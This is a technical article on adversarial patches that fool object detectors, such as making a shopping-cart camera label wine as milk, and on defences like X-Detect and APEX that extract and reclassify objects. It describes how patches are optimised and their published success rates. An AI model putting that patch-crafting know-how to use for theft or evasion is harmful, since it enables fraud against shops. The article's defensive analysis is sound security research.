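# Detecting adversarial patches by extracting objects and classifying them

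## Adversarial patches and the idea of checking the object a second time

An adversarial patch is a visible pattern that covers a limited area and makes a computer vision model give a wrong output. An attacker computes the pattern against a model, prints it, and puts it where a camera will see it. The targets here are object detectors, which find and name the things in an image and are used in shops, cars and security cameras. Many defences try to detect the patch itself. Others cut the object out of the scene, classify it with a second method, and raise an alarm if the result differs from the detector's. *X-Detect* (Hofman, Giloni and colleagues, 2023) is the most fully worked example of this second approach, built for shopping carts that recognise what a customer puts into them.

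### What a detector reports, and what a patch changes

A classifier gives an image one label, while a detector gives a list of objects. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses the standard notation $\{(b_i, c_i, s_i)\}$ for this list, where $b_i$ is the bounding box (a rectangle around object $i$), $c_i$ is the object's class and $s_i$ is a confidence between 0 and 1.

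The detector picks its short list of objects from a much longer list of candidate boxes. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) attacks YOLO v2, a fast detector that lays a 19 × 19 grid over the image and predicts five boxes per cell, 1,805 in all. For each box, YOLO v2 predicts the probability that the box contains an object and a probability for each of 80 classes. It multiplies the object probability by the highest class probability and drops the box if the product is below a threshold (25% by default). It then removes boxes that overlap a better one. An attacker can therefore try to change whether the detector keeps a box or which class it assigns to the box.

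Much of the early work on fooling such models changed every pixel of the image by a tiny amount. In symbols the attacked image is $x' = x + \delta$, where no entry of $\delta$ exceeds some small $\varepsilon$, and a person looking at $x'$ notices nothing. This is hard to do to a real object in front of a real camera, because the change has to cover the whole picture. A patch works the other way round:

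$$x' = (1 - M) \odot x + M \odot p$$

Here $M$ is a mask that equals 1 inside a small region and 0 everywhere else, $p$ is the patch, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The attacker can print anything inside the region, however conspicuous, but cannot change the rest of the image.

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, introduced the idea for classifiers. They chose the patch by solving

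$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\left[\log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid A(p,x,l,t))\right]$$

where $A$ pastes patch $p$ into image $x$ at location $l$ after a transformation $t$ (a rotation, a change of scale), and $\hat{y}$ is the class the attacker wants. The average over images, places and transformations is what makes the result portable: the patch has to work in scenes that the attacker has never seen. In their demonstration a classifier named a photograph of a table with a banana on it "banana" with 97% confidence. With a printed sticker lying on the table, it answered "toaster" with 99%.

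### The wine and the milk

Hofman and colleagues give the example of a store that clips a removable unit with a camera onto its ordinary carts, and a detector recognises each product as it goes in. The unit is attractive because it costs less than other automated checkout systems, which often require extensive changes to the store. A customer could stick a patch on an expensive bottle of wine and make the detector identify it as a carton of milk.

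Experiments support the threat illustrated by the wine and milk example. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Bias-based Universal Adversarial Patch Attack for Automatic Check-out*, photographed four products from several angles and distances and submitted the 80 pictures to the product recognition services of two large Chinese shopping platforms, Taobao and JD. Taobao identified 100% of them correctly and JD 95%. With printed patches stuck on the products, accuracy fell to 56.25% and 55%. One of the patched products was milk, which was identified as "decorations". These services name the product in a picture, which makes them easier to attack than a detector in a moving cart, so the figures don't carry over directly. But they show that a patch from an ordinary office printer can mislead a commercial system whose internals the attacker has never seen. Supermarket goods are also already covered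 in tags and brand stickers, as Liu, Wang and colleagues point out, so one more sticker is not conspicuous.

### Three goals and too many names

An attacker can use a patch to hide an object from a detector, change the object's label while keeping its box, or make the detector report an object that does not exist. The wine-and-milk fraud is a relabelling attack.

The literature has no agreed names for these attacks, and "creation attack" can mislead even a careful reader because it has been used for two different ones. Hofman and colleagues use it for relabelling, but five years earlier Eykholt and colleagues had used it for stickers that make a detector see a stop sign where there is none. Hofman and colleagues cite *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2021) for the term, but that paper uses "classification attack" instead and counts hiding as a special case in which the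 wrong class is "background". *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) and *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) come closest to a neutral vocabulary. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) takes its terms from statistics, and *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks into only two goals.

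| Work | Hiding | Relabelling | Inventing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofman and colleagues | disappearance | creation | illusion |
| Eykholt and colleagues | disappearance | no name | creation |
| Zhu and colleagues | disappearing (a kind of classification attack) | classification | no name |
| Nguyen and colleagues | vanishing | miscategorization | fabrication |
| *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* | vanishing | mislabeling | fabrication |
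| Xiang and Mittal | hiding, or false-negative | false-positive | false-positive |
| Zheng and colleagues | hiding | no name | appearing |

Zhu and colleagues have some reason to group attacks that change an object's label with attacks that hide the object. They ran several patch attacks on one photograph of a person, against Faster R-CNN (a detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them). Some patches made it report a bird, and others made it report nothing. An attacker who only lowers the detector's score for the right answer doesn't control which wrong answer replaces it. The thief with the wine needs that control, since the cart has to report something cheap.

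Which goal matters most depends on the use. Xiang and Mittal concentrate on hiding because a self-driving car will still brake if it mistakes another car for a pedestrian, but not if it fails to detect the other car at all. In a shopping cart, relabelling matters most because the label sets the price. This limits what the cart's designers can borrow from other work, since the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues covers eleven defences but tests hiding and appearing, without measuring relabelling as a separate goal.

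### What the attacker knows

A patch computed against the exact detector in the cart is a more serious threat than one computed against another detector in the hope that it will also work on the cart's. Hofman and colleagues distinguish five levels of attacker knowledge.

| Level | The attacker knows |
|---|---|
| Model-agnostic | nothing about the target detector |
| Model-specific | its algorithm, such as Faster R-CNN |
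| Gray-box | its algorithm and architecture, but not its trained weights |
| White-box | algorithm, architecture and weights |
| Adaptive | all of that, and the settings of the defence too |

Other authors draw the lines elsewhere. For Nguyen and colleagues "gray-box" covers any incomplete knowledge, which would take in the model-specific level as well.

At the lower levels, the experiments test whether patches transfer between detectors. Hofman and colleagues computed their patches against one white-box detector, then tested them on the same network retrained from different random seeds (the gray-box level) and on different algorithms (the model-agnostic level). This leaves out an attacker who knows nothing about the detector's insides but can send it pictures and read the scores. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues,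 2026) describes such an attack. It tries a patch, checks the confidence of the correct class, adjusts the pixels and the position, and enlarges the patch only when progress stalls. On YOLOv5 it suppressed the correct class in 77.5% of images. In one physical example, a printed patch changed the detector's label from bicycle (confidence 0.95) to motorbike (0.36). Someone who could experiment at leisure with a cart, or with a copy of its software that returns scores, would be much better placed than the model-agnostic attacker in the experiments.

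### A second opinion in four steps

Hofman and colleagues set three requirements for a defence in a shop. It has to raise the alarm in time to stop the theft. It has to give a reason that staff can check, because a false alarm accuses an honest customer of stealing. It also has to handle unfamiliar patches of any shape, colour or texture, which is a reason not to train it on a collection of known ones. Ideally, shops could also add products, as they do daily, without retraining a model each time.

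Their extraction check tries to meet all of this in four steps.

1. Extract: a segmentation model, which traces outlines, cuts the main object out of the scene and discards the background.
2. Classify: a matching program compares the cut-out with stored pictures of every product and takes the label of the closest ones (it counts matching spots found by SIFT, a hand-designed method, and lets the nearest neighbours vote).
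3. Compare: the program sets this label beside the class that the target detector reported.
4. Raise an alarm if the two differ.

The target detector labels the patched bottle as milk. If the cut-out still looks more like the stored pictures of wine than like those of any other product, the two labels disagree and the alarm goes off. A person can see why by looking at the bottle, the stored picture of wine, and the lines joining the spots that match. Adding a new product requires only a few new pictures.

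Before X-Detect, Xiang and Mittal had sketched the same basic idea in a few lines of pseudocode, as an extension to a defence against hiding attacks. Their sketch passes the contents of each box that the detector reports to a second classifier and treats a different label as a sign of attack. It keeps the whole rectangle, including the background, and relies on a classifier hardened against patches. In X-Detect, Hofman and colleagues instead cut the object out along its outline and use a different method of recognition.

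The comparison needs two labels, so it is best suited to patches that change an object's label. Hofman and colleagues therefore built test cases in which the detector still found an object, in roughly the right box, but gave it the wrong class.

### Counting the errors

An alarm can miss an attack or go off on a clean scene, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show how often each error happens. Suppose a tester runs 100 attacked scenes and 100 clean ones.

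| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 attacked scenes | 90 | 10 |
| 100 clean scenes | 5 | 95 |

The true positive rate is the share of attacked scenes that raise an alarm, here 90/100 = 90%. The false positive rate is the share of clean scenes that raise one, here 5/100 = 5%. Neither rate means much alone. For example, a program that always sounds the alarm has a true positive rate of 100%.

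The true positive rate also depends on which scenes go into the first row. Hofman and colleagues count only attacks that fooled the target detector. This is sensible, since a failed patch does no harm, but it means that their rate describes only the patches that worked. A "false-positive attack" in Xiang and Mittal's sense causes the detector to make a mistake about an object, whereas the false positive rate above measures the alarm's mistakes about attacks.

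### The central bet

Why should the second label be right when the first is wrong? The detector itself can be written as a chain $h(g(S(x)))$, where $S$ resizes and normalises the image, $g$ extracts features and $h$ turns them into boxes and labels. To make wine look like milk, the attacker searches for a patch that lowers the error

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\tau}\; L\big(h(g(S(A(x,p,\tau)))),\; \text{milk}\big)$$

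where $L$ measures how far the output is from "milk" and $\tau$ stands for the viewing conditions. The segmentation model and the matching program appear nowhere in that expression. Nothing in the search pushed the patch towards fooling them.

Hofman and colleagues assume, without qualification, that "any change in the attack environment will harm the patch's capabilities". X-Detect uses this assumption in two checks. The extraction check changes the task from detecting objects in a scene to classifying one object cut out of it. The scene-processing check keeps the target detector but runs it again on an altered scene, for example one that has been blurred or darkened.

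This is too strong as a universal claim. In *DPatch*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) computed a patch against YOLO and tried it on Faster R-CNN, whose mean average precision (a score out of 100 for finding and naming objects) fell from 75.1 to 1.72. A patch made for Faster R-CNN lowered YOLO's score from 65.7 to 0.02. Eykholt and colleagues made a stop-sign poster for YOLO v2 that fooled both it and Faster R-CNN in about 86% of video frames in the laboratory. Outdoors, it fooled YOLO v2 in 72.5% of frames and Faster R-CNN in 40.2%. The cart experiments show a steeper loss, with patches succeeding in 80% of white-box cases, 74% of gray-box ones, 33% of model-specific ones and 28% of model-agnostic ones. Changing the detector therefore usually weakens a patch, sometimes a lot and sometimes hardly at all.

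The scene-processing form is difficult because attackers who target real objects already train their patches to work despite the image changes that occur under a camera, such as rotation and changes in brightness. The extra processing has to go beyond the changes covered in that training without making the detector less accurate on clean scenes.

Switching from classification to detection is a bigger change than switching detectors, and there is early evidence that it stops patches from working. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) gave YOLO and Faster R-CNN images and videos of stop signs that others had altered to fool a classifier. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. Liu, Yang and colleagues found that the toaster patch did not change Faster R-CNN's output.

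But both of these results concern patches made for a classifier and tried on a detector, and the defence needs patches made for a detector to fail on a classifier. Liu, Yang and colleagues argue that a detector is hard to fool because it examines so many regions (about 20,000 in Faster R-CNN) that a patch made for a classifier cannot mislead it in all of them. That explanation doesn't work in reverse, because a program that looks at one cut-out bottle examines only one region. If a patch made for the detector fails there, it must be because the background has gone or because counting matching spots has little in common with what a neural network does. The defence therefore depends less on checking the object a second time than on how much the second method differs from the first, and on the cut-out being good enough to classify.

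## Extracting the object from the scene

The extraction check classifies a cut-out, so its result depends on what the cut-out contains. A cut-out showing half a bottle, or a bottle plus the shopper's fingers, may not resemble any stored picture. There are several ways to make the cut-out, and they fail differently when the scene contains a patch.

### Boxes, outlines and what stays inside them

The extraction method that takes the least computation is to crop the image to the bounding box that the target detector has already reported. Few products are rectangular, so the crop keeps background in the corners and parts of nearby objects. The method also relies on the detector under attack, so a patch that shifts or removes the box also spoils the crop.

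Detectors usually discard boxes whose confidence falls below a cut-off between 0.5 and 0.7. APEX, a defence that Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) presented at USENIX Security in *Adversarial Patch EXterminator*, lowers this cut-off to 0.1. It can then still crop an object whose score has dropped because of a patch, though many of the extra boxes will contain no object.

An instance segmentation model outlines and labels each object in an image. Mask R-CNN, the standard design, is Faster R-CNN with an extra branch that predicts a mask, the set of pixels inside each box that belong to the object. PointRend, which Hofman and colleagues cite for object extraction, sharpens masks by recomputing them at uncertain points, mostly along the object's edge. Keeping only the pixels inside the mask removes nearly all the background and preserves whatever is on the object's surface.

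Segment Anything (SAM), which Meta released in 2023, is more general. It takes a point or a box as a prompt and returns an outline without a class label. It doesn't need training on new products, but a user or another program has to supply the prompt. If the prompt is the detector's box, SAM depends on the detector too. If it is a point in the middle of the object, the point may fall on the patch, and SAM may outline the patch instead of the bottle. (SAM is good at outlining patches, and APEX uses it for that.) The newer SAM 3 also takes text prompts, and its detector recognises and locates objects jointly, as *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (2026) describes. This is convenient, but it makes extraction depend on recognition, which a relabelling patch disrupts.

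| Method | Background in the cut-out | Patch on the object | What has to work first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop along the detector's box | corners, parts of neighbours | stays | the detector's box |
| Crop along low-confidence boxes | the same, plus crops with no object | stays | a weak response from the detector |
| Instance segmentation | almost none | stays | the segmentation model's own detection |
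| SAM | almost none | stays, unless SAM outlines it separately | a well-placed point or box |

None of these methods reliably removes a patch that sits on the object. Let $E$ be the extraction mask, which equals 1 on the pixels that the method keeps. With $M$ for the patch's area and $p$ for its pattern, as before, the cut-out of the attacked scene $x'$ is

$$E \odot x' = E \odot (1 - M) \odot x \; + \; E \odot M \odot p$$

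If the patch lies wholly on the object and the outline is perfect, the last term is the entire patch. Cutting away the background also makes the patch a larger part of what remains. For example, if a bottle fills 60% of a 120 × 400 pixel box, a 60 × 60 pixel patch on its label takes up 7.5% of the box crop and 12.5% of the outlined bottle.

Extraction removes a patch that lies beside the object, because $E \odot M = 0$. The patch can still distort the object's outline, since the segmentation model computes $E$ from the whole scene. *On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-based Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Kontár and Horváth, 2022) cites earlier work in which a patch in the surroundings created "dead zones" for one class of object. Networks that took in more of the scene at once were more sensitive to the patch.

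### Does the outline survive the patch?

Hofman and colleagues argue that patch attacks on detectors change an object's class without changing its outline. They conclude that "the patch will not affect the object extraction model's output". X-Detect relies on this conclusion, but its results measure how well the whole system raises alarms, so a badly extracted bottle that still set off the alarm would count as a success.

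The assumption is plausible for relabelling attacks. The thief wants the cart to find a product and charge for milk, so the thief has no reason to disturb the box. Mask R-CNN also predicts class and outline in separate branches, and Kontár and Horváth expected, but did not test, that a patch could change the predicted class while leaving the mask much the same. However, the branches are not fully independent, because the standard Mask R-CNN predicts one mask for every class and uses the mask of the winning class. A bottle labelled as milk would get the mask predicted for milk cartons. SAM avoids this problem because it doesn't predict classes.

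The test cases in the cart experiments also favour the assumption, because they include only patches that leave the detector's box roughly in place, and these are the least likely to disturb an outline.

The assumption is less likely to hold under hiding attacks. An instance segmentation model has to detect an object before it can outline it, so an attack that prevents detection also removes the mask. In *Fashion-Guided Adversarial Attack on Person Segmentation*, Treu, Le and colleagues (2021) added computed textures to people's clothes in digital images to hide the people from YOLACT, a fast instance segmentation model. They scored how well the masks after the attack matched those before it, with 100 being a perfect match. The score was 58.37 with random noise, 36.75 with an attack on the class branch alone, and 18.40 with an attack on both branches. So masks disappeared even when the attack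 didn't target them, probably because people with low class scores were dropped from the output. The textures covered whole garments, a much larger area than a sticker.

#### Tests of patches against segmentation models

Early results on attacks against segmentation were reassuring. *Traits & Transferability of Adversarial Examples against Instance Segmentation & Object Detection* (2018) ran attacked images through Mask R-CNN and found no discernible difference in the output. The survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) describes an experiment by Nesti and colleagues on street scenes. Patches lowered the accuracy of semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, but corrupted it less easily than they do classifiers and detectors.

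Attackers later got better at fooling segmentation networks. Kontár and Horváth trained a small segmentation network on computer-generated pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders, and computed patches for 100 test images. About 95% of the output pixels changed as intended. Most of these attacks changed the object's class but kept its shape, though the same method could also erase part or all of an object from the output. A printed patch that had been computed in simulation made the network classify a real cylinder as a cube. In street photographs, a 2 × 2 pixel patch on a parked car's lamp changed the class of 7,461 pixels, and another attack removed a pedestrian completely from the output.

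A program that only needs a cut-out can tolerate relabelling but not erasing. If every pixel of the wine bottle changes from "wine" to "milk", the program can still cut along the edge of the "milk" and get a good picture of the bottle, but it can't find the bottle to cut out if those pixels change to "background".

Kontár and Horváth also argue that a patch cannot produce every possible outline. A region of $W \times H$ pixels with $D$ possible classes has $D^{WH}$ possible output maps, which for a 10 × 10 region and four classes is about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$. Changes to a small patch can only move the network among a limited number of linear pieces, too few to reach all those maps. However, an attacker only needs an outline that is sufficiently bad, and Kontár and Horváth concede that the limit doesn't make such attacks impractical.

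*SwitchPatch* (2025) suggests that some earlier attacks looked weak because their patches were badly optimised, which can make a segmentation network look more robust than it is. Its own patches had success rates between 75.5% and 90.6% against three semantic segmentation networks. The optimisation used a weight mask to focus on the victim object. Without that mask, success against SegFormer in one scenario fell from 83.1% to 10.7%, while success against the older DeepLabV3 only fell from 90.3% to 87.8%.

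SAM outlines objects without labelling them, so an attack has to damage the outline itself. *Robustness of SAM* (2023) replaced part of each image with random noise. SAM still worked when the noise took up 10%, 20% or 40% of the pixels, but did significantly worse on most of the example images at 60% and above. This suggests that a small sticker would not ruin the outline merely by covering part of the product. SAM was also moderately robust to FGSM and PGD, two standard attacks, but these make slight changes all over the image, so the results are a poor guide to how a patch would affect it.

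SAM 3 is vulnerable to an attacker who can alter the whole image. *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* (2026) computed a single perturbation for use on any image, which lowered mask average precision (a score for finding and outlining objects) to 18.73% in tests with text prompts. A perturbation computed with a grid of points still lowered the score to between 26% and 28% in tests with text prompts, so the attacker doesn't have to know which kind of prompt the defender will use.

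In most of these attacks, the attacker computed the pattern against the segmentation model itself. In the shopping-cart fraud, a thief who doesn't know about the defence would compute it against the detector instead. The closest evidence on transfer comes from *Scale-free and Task-agnostic Attack* (2022), which computed patterns resembling dirt on a camera lens against Mask R-CNN and applied them to other models. PointRend's mean average precision fell from 37.1 to 10.1, and that of SOLO, another instance segmentation model, from 34.9 to 9.4. These drops may overstate the danger to X-Detect, because the patterns imitated dirt across the lens rather than a sticker on a bottle. Average precision also counts a mask as correct only if its class is right, so a change of label alone would lower the score even if the mask stayed the same.

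Another reason for caution about PointRend is that its usual instance segmentation version is built on Mask R-CNN, which is itself built on Faster R-CNN, the white-box target in the cart experiments. The extraction step may therefore share much of its design with the detector it is meant to check, and a patch is more likely to transfer between similar models. SAM is less similar to Faster R-CNN and would be safer in this respect, provided that the prompt is sound.

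None of these experiments directly tests the assumption by taking scenes with relabelling patches made for a detector, running them through a separate segmentation model, and comparing the outlines while ignoring the labels. Until someone does, the assumption is a reasonable guess for relabelling patches. It is a poor guess for hiding attacks, and it is false for patches designed to target the segmentation model.

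### APEX and the boxes that detectors throw away

Wang and colleagues designed APEX mainly to detect hiding attacks. They reason that a hiding patch lowers the detector's confidence in an object below the usual threshold but cannot lower it to nearly zero, and that the patch normally lies on or near the object. Low-confidence boxes should therefore help locate the patch. Cropping to these boxes also makes a small patch larger relative to the picture, so the background no longer masks its unusual texture.

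To choose the threshold, they ran YOLOv3 at different settings on three image collections and counted how many of the annotated people it detected. The collections were INRIA, which contains photographs of pedestrians, COCO, which contains everyday scenes, and FLIR, which contains infrared images.

| Lowest confidence accepted | INRIA (1,837 people) | COCO (8,939) | FLIR (13,094) |
|---|---|---|---|
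| 0.025 | 98.91% | 93.59% | 99.37% |
| 0.05 | 98.53% | 90.04% | 98.56% |
| 0.10 | 96.84% | 80.88% | 88.92% |
| 0.15 | 89.10% | 67.96% | 78.39% |

Wang and colleagues settled on 0.1 as a compromise between recall and running time. At that setting, 58 people in INRIA, 1,709 in COCO and 1,451 in FLIR have no box. APEX loses a few more because it discards boxes smaller than 16 × 16 pixels. The paper doesn't state whether these images carried patches. If they were clean, more people would probably be missed in attacked scenes.

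The later stages can only examine objects that extraction has cropped. If extraction recovers a share $r$ of the attacked objects and the later stages catch a share $q$ of those, the system catches $r \times q$. With the COCO figure of 0.8088 for $r$, the system would miss about 19% of attacks even if the later stages were flawless. If they caught 90% of the attacked objects they received, the system would catch about 73% overall. The same limit applies to an extraction check in a shop, but $r$ has to be measured on pictures of groceries.

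APEX merges overlapping boxes and favors larger ones so that the crop doesn't cut through a patch. This makes sense for finding patches, but it would be a problem for an extraction check because one large crop could contain both the wine and the product next to it.

#### Two heatmaps, SAM and a repair

For every crop, APEX computes two maps of suspicious areas. The blur heatmap starts from a blurred copy, in which natural textures fade while a patch's blocks of colour remain. It compares each small block of pixels $P$ with a neighbouring block $Q$ through their mutual information,

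$$MI(P,Q) = \sum_{u,v} p(u,v)\,\log \frac{p(u,v)}{p(u)\,p(v)}$$

where $p(u,v)$ is how often brightness $u$ in one block coincides with brightness $v$ at the same position in the other. Neighbouring parts of a natural scene tend to predict each other, and Wang and colleagues expect this to break down where a patch begins. They multiply the resulting map by a factor that grows with local entropy, a measure of how varied the pixels are. (As printed, the formula would make low mutual information cold instead of hot, so an inversion seems to be missing from it.)

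To build the boundary heatmap, APEX measures the direction and strength of brightness changes at three image sizes and marks abrupt edges, where either one changes suddenly. The heatmap is meant to catch patches whose colours match the background but whose edges don't.

APEX averages the two maps with equal weight and keeps the hottest 15% of pixels, which gives a rough region $B$. It also asks SAM for every segment $M_k$ that it can find, and computes the share of each segment that lies in the hot region:

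$$r_k = \frac{|M_k \cap B|}{|M_k|}$$

A segment with a share above 0.7 counts as a patch. Finally, an inpainting model called LaMa replaces the patch and a thin margin around it with plausible background. APEX takes several seconds to process each image.

#### How well it works

Wang and colleagues tested eight kinds of patch on five detectors, and APEX gave the highest mean average precision in 37 of the 40 combinations. On Faster R-CNN, the well-known AdvPatch reduced the score to 43.82%, and APEX raised it to 88.46%. Naturalistic patches, which resemble things like dogs or flowers, were harder to defend against. The flower-like LAP patch reduced the score to 18.94%, and APEX raised it to 65.42%. At one metre, a printed AdvPatch hid people from YOLOv3 in 29.71% of cases without APEX and 3.74% with it. The physical test was fairly easy, because even without a defence the attack succeeded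 in under 30% of cases on every detector.

All of these patches hide people from detection. APEX might well also find a patch that makes a model misclassify wine as milk, since it looks for odd texture rather than a particular effect, but the experiments don't test this.

Wang and colleagues also switched off one component at a time. The table shows the effect of box extraction. Recall is the share of patches that APEX located, and F1 combines recall and precision.

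| Patch type | Box extraction | Recall | False positives | F1 | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-naturalistic | on | 82.42% | 5.63% | 0.871 | 88.46% |
| Non-naturalistic | off | 75.66% | 7.92% | 0.825 | 82.59% |
| Naturalistic | on | 67.84% | 11.45% | 0.805 | 77.24% |
| Naturalistic | off | 62.74% | 15.44% | 0.721 | 73.41% |
| Infrared | on | 66.38% | 19.46% | 0.702 | 63.11% |
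| Infrared | off | 62.55% | 18.29% | 0.686 | 59.38% |

Cropping raises recall by four to seven percentage points. It also reduces false positives, except on infrared images, where it slightly increases them. The full-system figures are identical to those for one attack of each type on Faster R-CNN (AdvPatch, DM-NAP and QR Code), so the results in each row probably come from a single attack.

The heatmaps matter more than the boxes. Without the blur heatmap, recall on non-naturalistic patches fell to 61.90%. Without the boundary heatmap, recall rose to 93.72%, but false positives also rose, to 23.97%. Wang and colleagues count an image as a false positive if APEX marks too large an area outside the real patches. Their images contain patches, so this figure shouldn't be compared with a false alarm rate on clean scenes.

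Wang and colleagues list four kinds of failure. The textures of abstract paintings make the heatmaps unreliable. In infrared images, too much blurring removes the patch's unusual texture. In very low light, even people have trouble seeing the patch. And when a patch has the shape of the object that APEX protects, such as a human silhouette over part of a body, the segmentation fails.

Two stages of APEX fail together on paintings. On 1,529 paintings of people, APEX lowered the success rate of AdvPatch from 71.52% to 17.65%, with false positives at 27.52%. Some of the errors occur because brush strokes look like patches. Detectors trained on photographs also miss many painted people, and APEX never searches parts of the picture where the detector hasn't drawn a box. Groceries could cause similar errors, since a wine label may well be an abstract painting.

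### Measuring the cut-outs

A designer can test extraction separately from the classifier and the alarm. The test requires photographs of each product in the same position in three conditions: clean, with a harmless sticker, and with a patch the same size as the sticker. The sticker shows how much damage comes from covering part of the product, and the patch shows how much the pattern adds. Some scenes should contain several products, and some should show a product in motion. *On the Robustness of Segment Anything* (2023) found that SAM is robust to most kinds of image damage but not to blur, and a bottle on its way into a cart is often blurred.

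A person then outlines each product by hand. If $A$ is that outline and $E$ the extracted one, their overlap is

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|E \cap A|}{|E \cup A|}$$

This score should not depend on the labels, or a change of class will look like a damaged outline. Overlap alone can still mislead. The earlier bottle covers 28,800 pixels, 3,600 of them patched. If the segmentation model leaves a hole exactly where the patch is, the overlap is 25,200/28,800 = 0.875, and the cut-out is better than a perfect one because it excludes the patch. If the model instead loses an unpatched strip of 3,600 pixels at the bottom, the overlap is again 0.875, but the patch remains. Also reporting the share of unpatched surface that survives helps separate these cases, since it is 100% with the hole and 86% with the lost strip. A model that outlines only the patch scores 0.125 on overlap and zero on surviving surface.

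Missed and merged objects need separate counts because an average over the successful masks does not show them. A product is missed if no mask overlaps it by at least, say, 0.5. Two products are merged if one mask covers most of both. A bottle can also merge with the hand holding it, which may be the most common kind of merge in a cart.

Extraction errors on clean scenes deserve the most attention. If extraction fails on a patched bottle, the fragment is unlikely to resemble milk in particular, so the two labels will probably still differ and trigger the alarm. If it fails on an honest customer's bottle, the labels also differ, and the customer is falsely accused. Hofman and colleagues reduce this risk somewhat by putting their stored pictures through extraction too, so that a model that always trims the bottle's neck trims it in both the stored pictures and the scene. That doesn't help when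 the extraction model returns no mask. The tester should record such scenes as a separate outcome, because counting them as "no alarm" will make extraction look better than it is.

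## Classifying the extracted object by comparison with prototype examples

X-Detect identifies an extracted product by comparing its image with prototypes, which are stored pictures of each product. Hofman and colleagues stored ten prototypes per product and used 20 products in their cart experiments, so X-Detect compared each extracted image with 200 prototypes.

A shop's range changes too often for an ordinary classifier trained on cut-outs to be a practical alternative. Govindappa (2026), in *Visual Product Search Benchmark*, argues that a classifier with a fixed list of classes needs frequent retraining as a catalogue changes, and performs worse when some products have many pictures and others very few. With prototypes, the check doesn't need this retraining, but the target detector usually has a fixed list too and must be trained on a product before it can report it.

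The check cannot work for a product without prototypes. Suppose a store trains its detector to recognize a new wine but adds no prototype pictures of it. Every honest customer who buys the wine will set off the alarm, because the closest stored picture will show a different product. The store could skip the check whenever the detector reports a product without prototypes, but then a thief could use a patch that makes the detector report one of those products.

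### Choosing the prototypes

Ten pictures per product is more a convention than a calculated number. Commercial catalogues often have far fewer. One furniture catalogue that Govindappa describes has 85,165 pictures of 50,641 products, or about 1.7 each, but a catalogue of screws and clips has 16 computer-rendered views of every item.

The right number of prototypes depends mostly on the product's shape. In *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints*, the paper that describes SIFT in full, Lowe (2004) recommends storing a view at least every 30 degrees, so that an object is never turned more than 15 degrees from the nearest view. A full turn of a wine bottle therefore takes twelve pictures. Ten evenly spaced pictures would be 36 degrees apart, which is slightly too sparse, and would leave none for a bottle lying down or seen from above. Lowe reports reliable recognition of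 textured flat surfaces turned by up to 50 degrees, compared with about 30 degrees for solid objects, so flat printed surfaces need fewer pictures. Four could cover the sides of a milk carton, one facing each side, because the camera is never more than 45 degrees from the nearest view. A store would do better to give the bottle more than ten prototypes and the carton fewer.

Lighting matters less than viewpoint, because SIFT cancels overall changes in brightness and contrast. It doesn't cancel glare or a shadow across a curved label, so at least some prototypes should come from the cart's own camera under the shop's lights. Suppliers' pictures already exist, but someone has to look at each one before it is used as a prototype. In *Bridging the Catalog-to-Real Gap*, Zhang, Mazumder and Lomakin (2026) found advertising material, missing views and pictures filed under the wrong product in the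 catalogue they used at Walmart.

The prototypes must also go through the same extraction as the input. If they show the inside of a cart, the wire mesh will produce keypoints in all of them, and a cut-out that still contains a bit of mesh can match any product. Placing the cut-out bottle on a black background also adds a sharp contour, and SIFT may find keypoints where that contour bends. Since most bottles have similar shoulders, these keypoints make all bottles look more alike. X-Detect takes its SIFT program from OpenCV, a free software library whose functions accept a mask, so the program can search the original picture for keypoints and ignore everything outside the product's outline. Shrinking the mask by a few pixels also helps, because the description of a keypoint near the edge includes some of the image beyond that edge.

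#### By hand or by algorithm

A person can choose prototypes by putting the product on a turntable and photographing it at fixed angles. This takes minutes and can be done on the day a product arrives. But people may choose tidy pictures, with the label facing forwards and no hand in the way, while customers drop bottles into carts at all angles.

An algorithm can choose from a larger collection. The training part of Superstore, the image set that Hofman and colleagues photographed in their cart, has 80 pictures of each product. The usual choice is medoids, which are the actual pictures that lie closest to the rest. For a product with pictures $X_c$, the algorithm looks for the set $S$ of ten that minimises

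$$\sum_{x \in X_c} \min_{m \in S} d(x, m)$$

where $d$ measures how different two pictures are. It makes sense to base $d$ on the number of matching keypoints, so that selection and classification use the same measure of likeness. Medoids represent common views well. A view that appears in only one picture adds only one term to the sum, though, and the algorithm may leave it uncovered.

Criticisms address this weakness. They are the pictures that the chosen prototypes represent worst, such as the only picture of an upside-down bottle. A person can review them, add the legitimate views to the prototypes and delete the mislabelled pictures.

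The two approaches work best in sequence. A new product has no collection of pictures to choose from, so the store should first photograph it on a turntable, then select medoids and criticisms once pictures from real carts have accumulated. The store should not automatically file those pictures under the detector's label, because after one successful theft, a patched wine bottle that the detector labeled as milk would become a prototype for milk.

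### How SIFT finds and matches keypoints

Lowe presents SIFT, a method that finds small distinctive spots, such as the dot of an "i" or the corner of a crest, and describes each so that it can still be recognized when the size, angle or lighting changes.

1. **Blur.** The program makes a series of copies $L(x, y, \sigma)$ of the greyscale image, each more blurred than the last. The width of the blur, $\sigma$, grows by a factor of $k = 2^{1/3} \approx 1.26$ per copy, so it doubles in three steps. After each doubling, called an octave, the program halves the size of the picture and continues.

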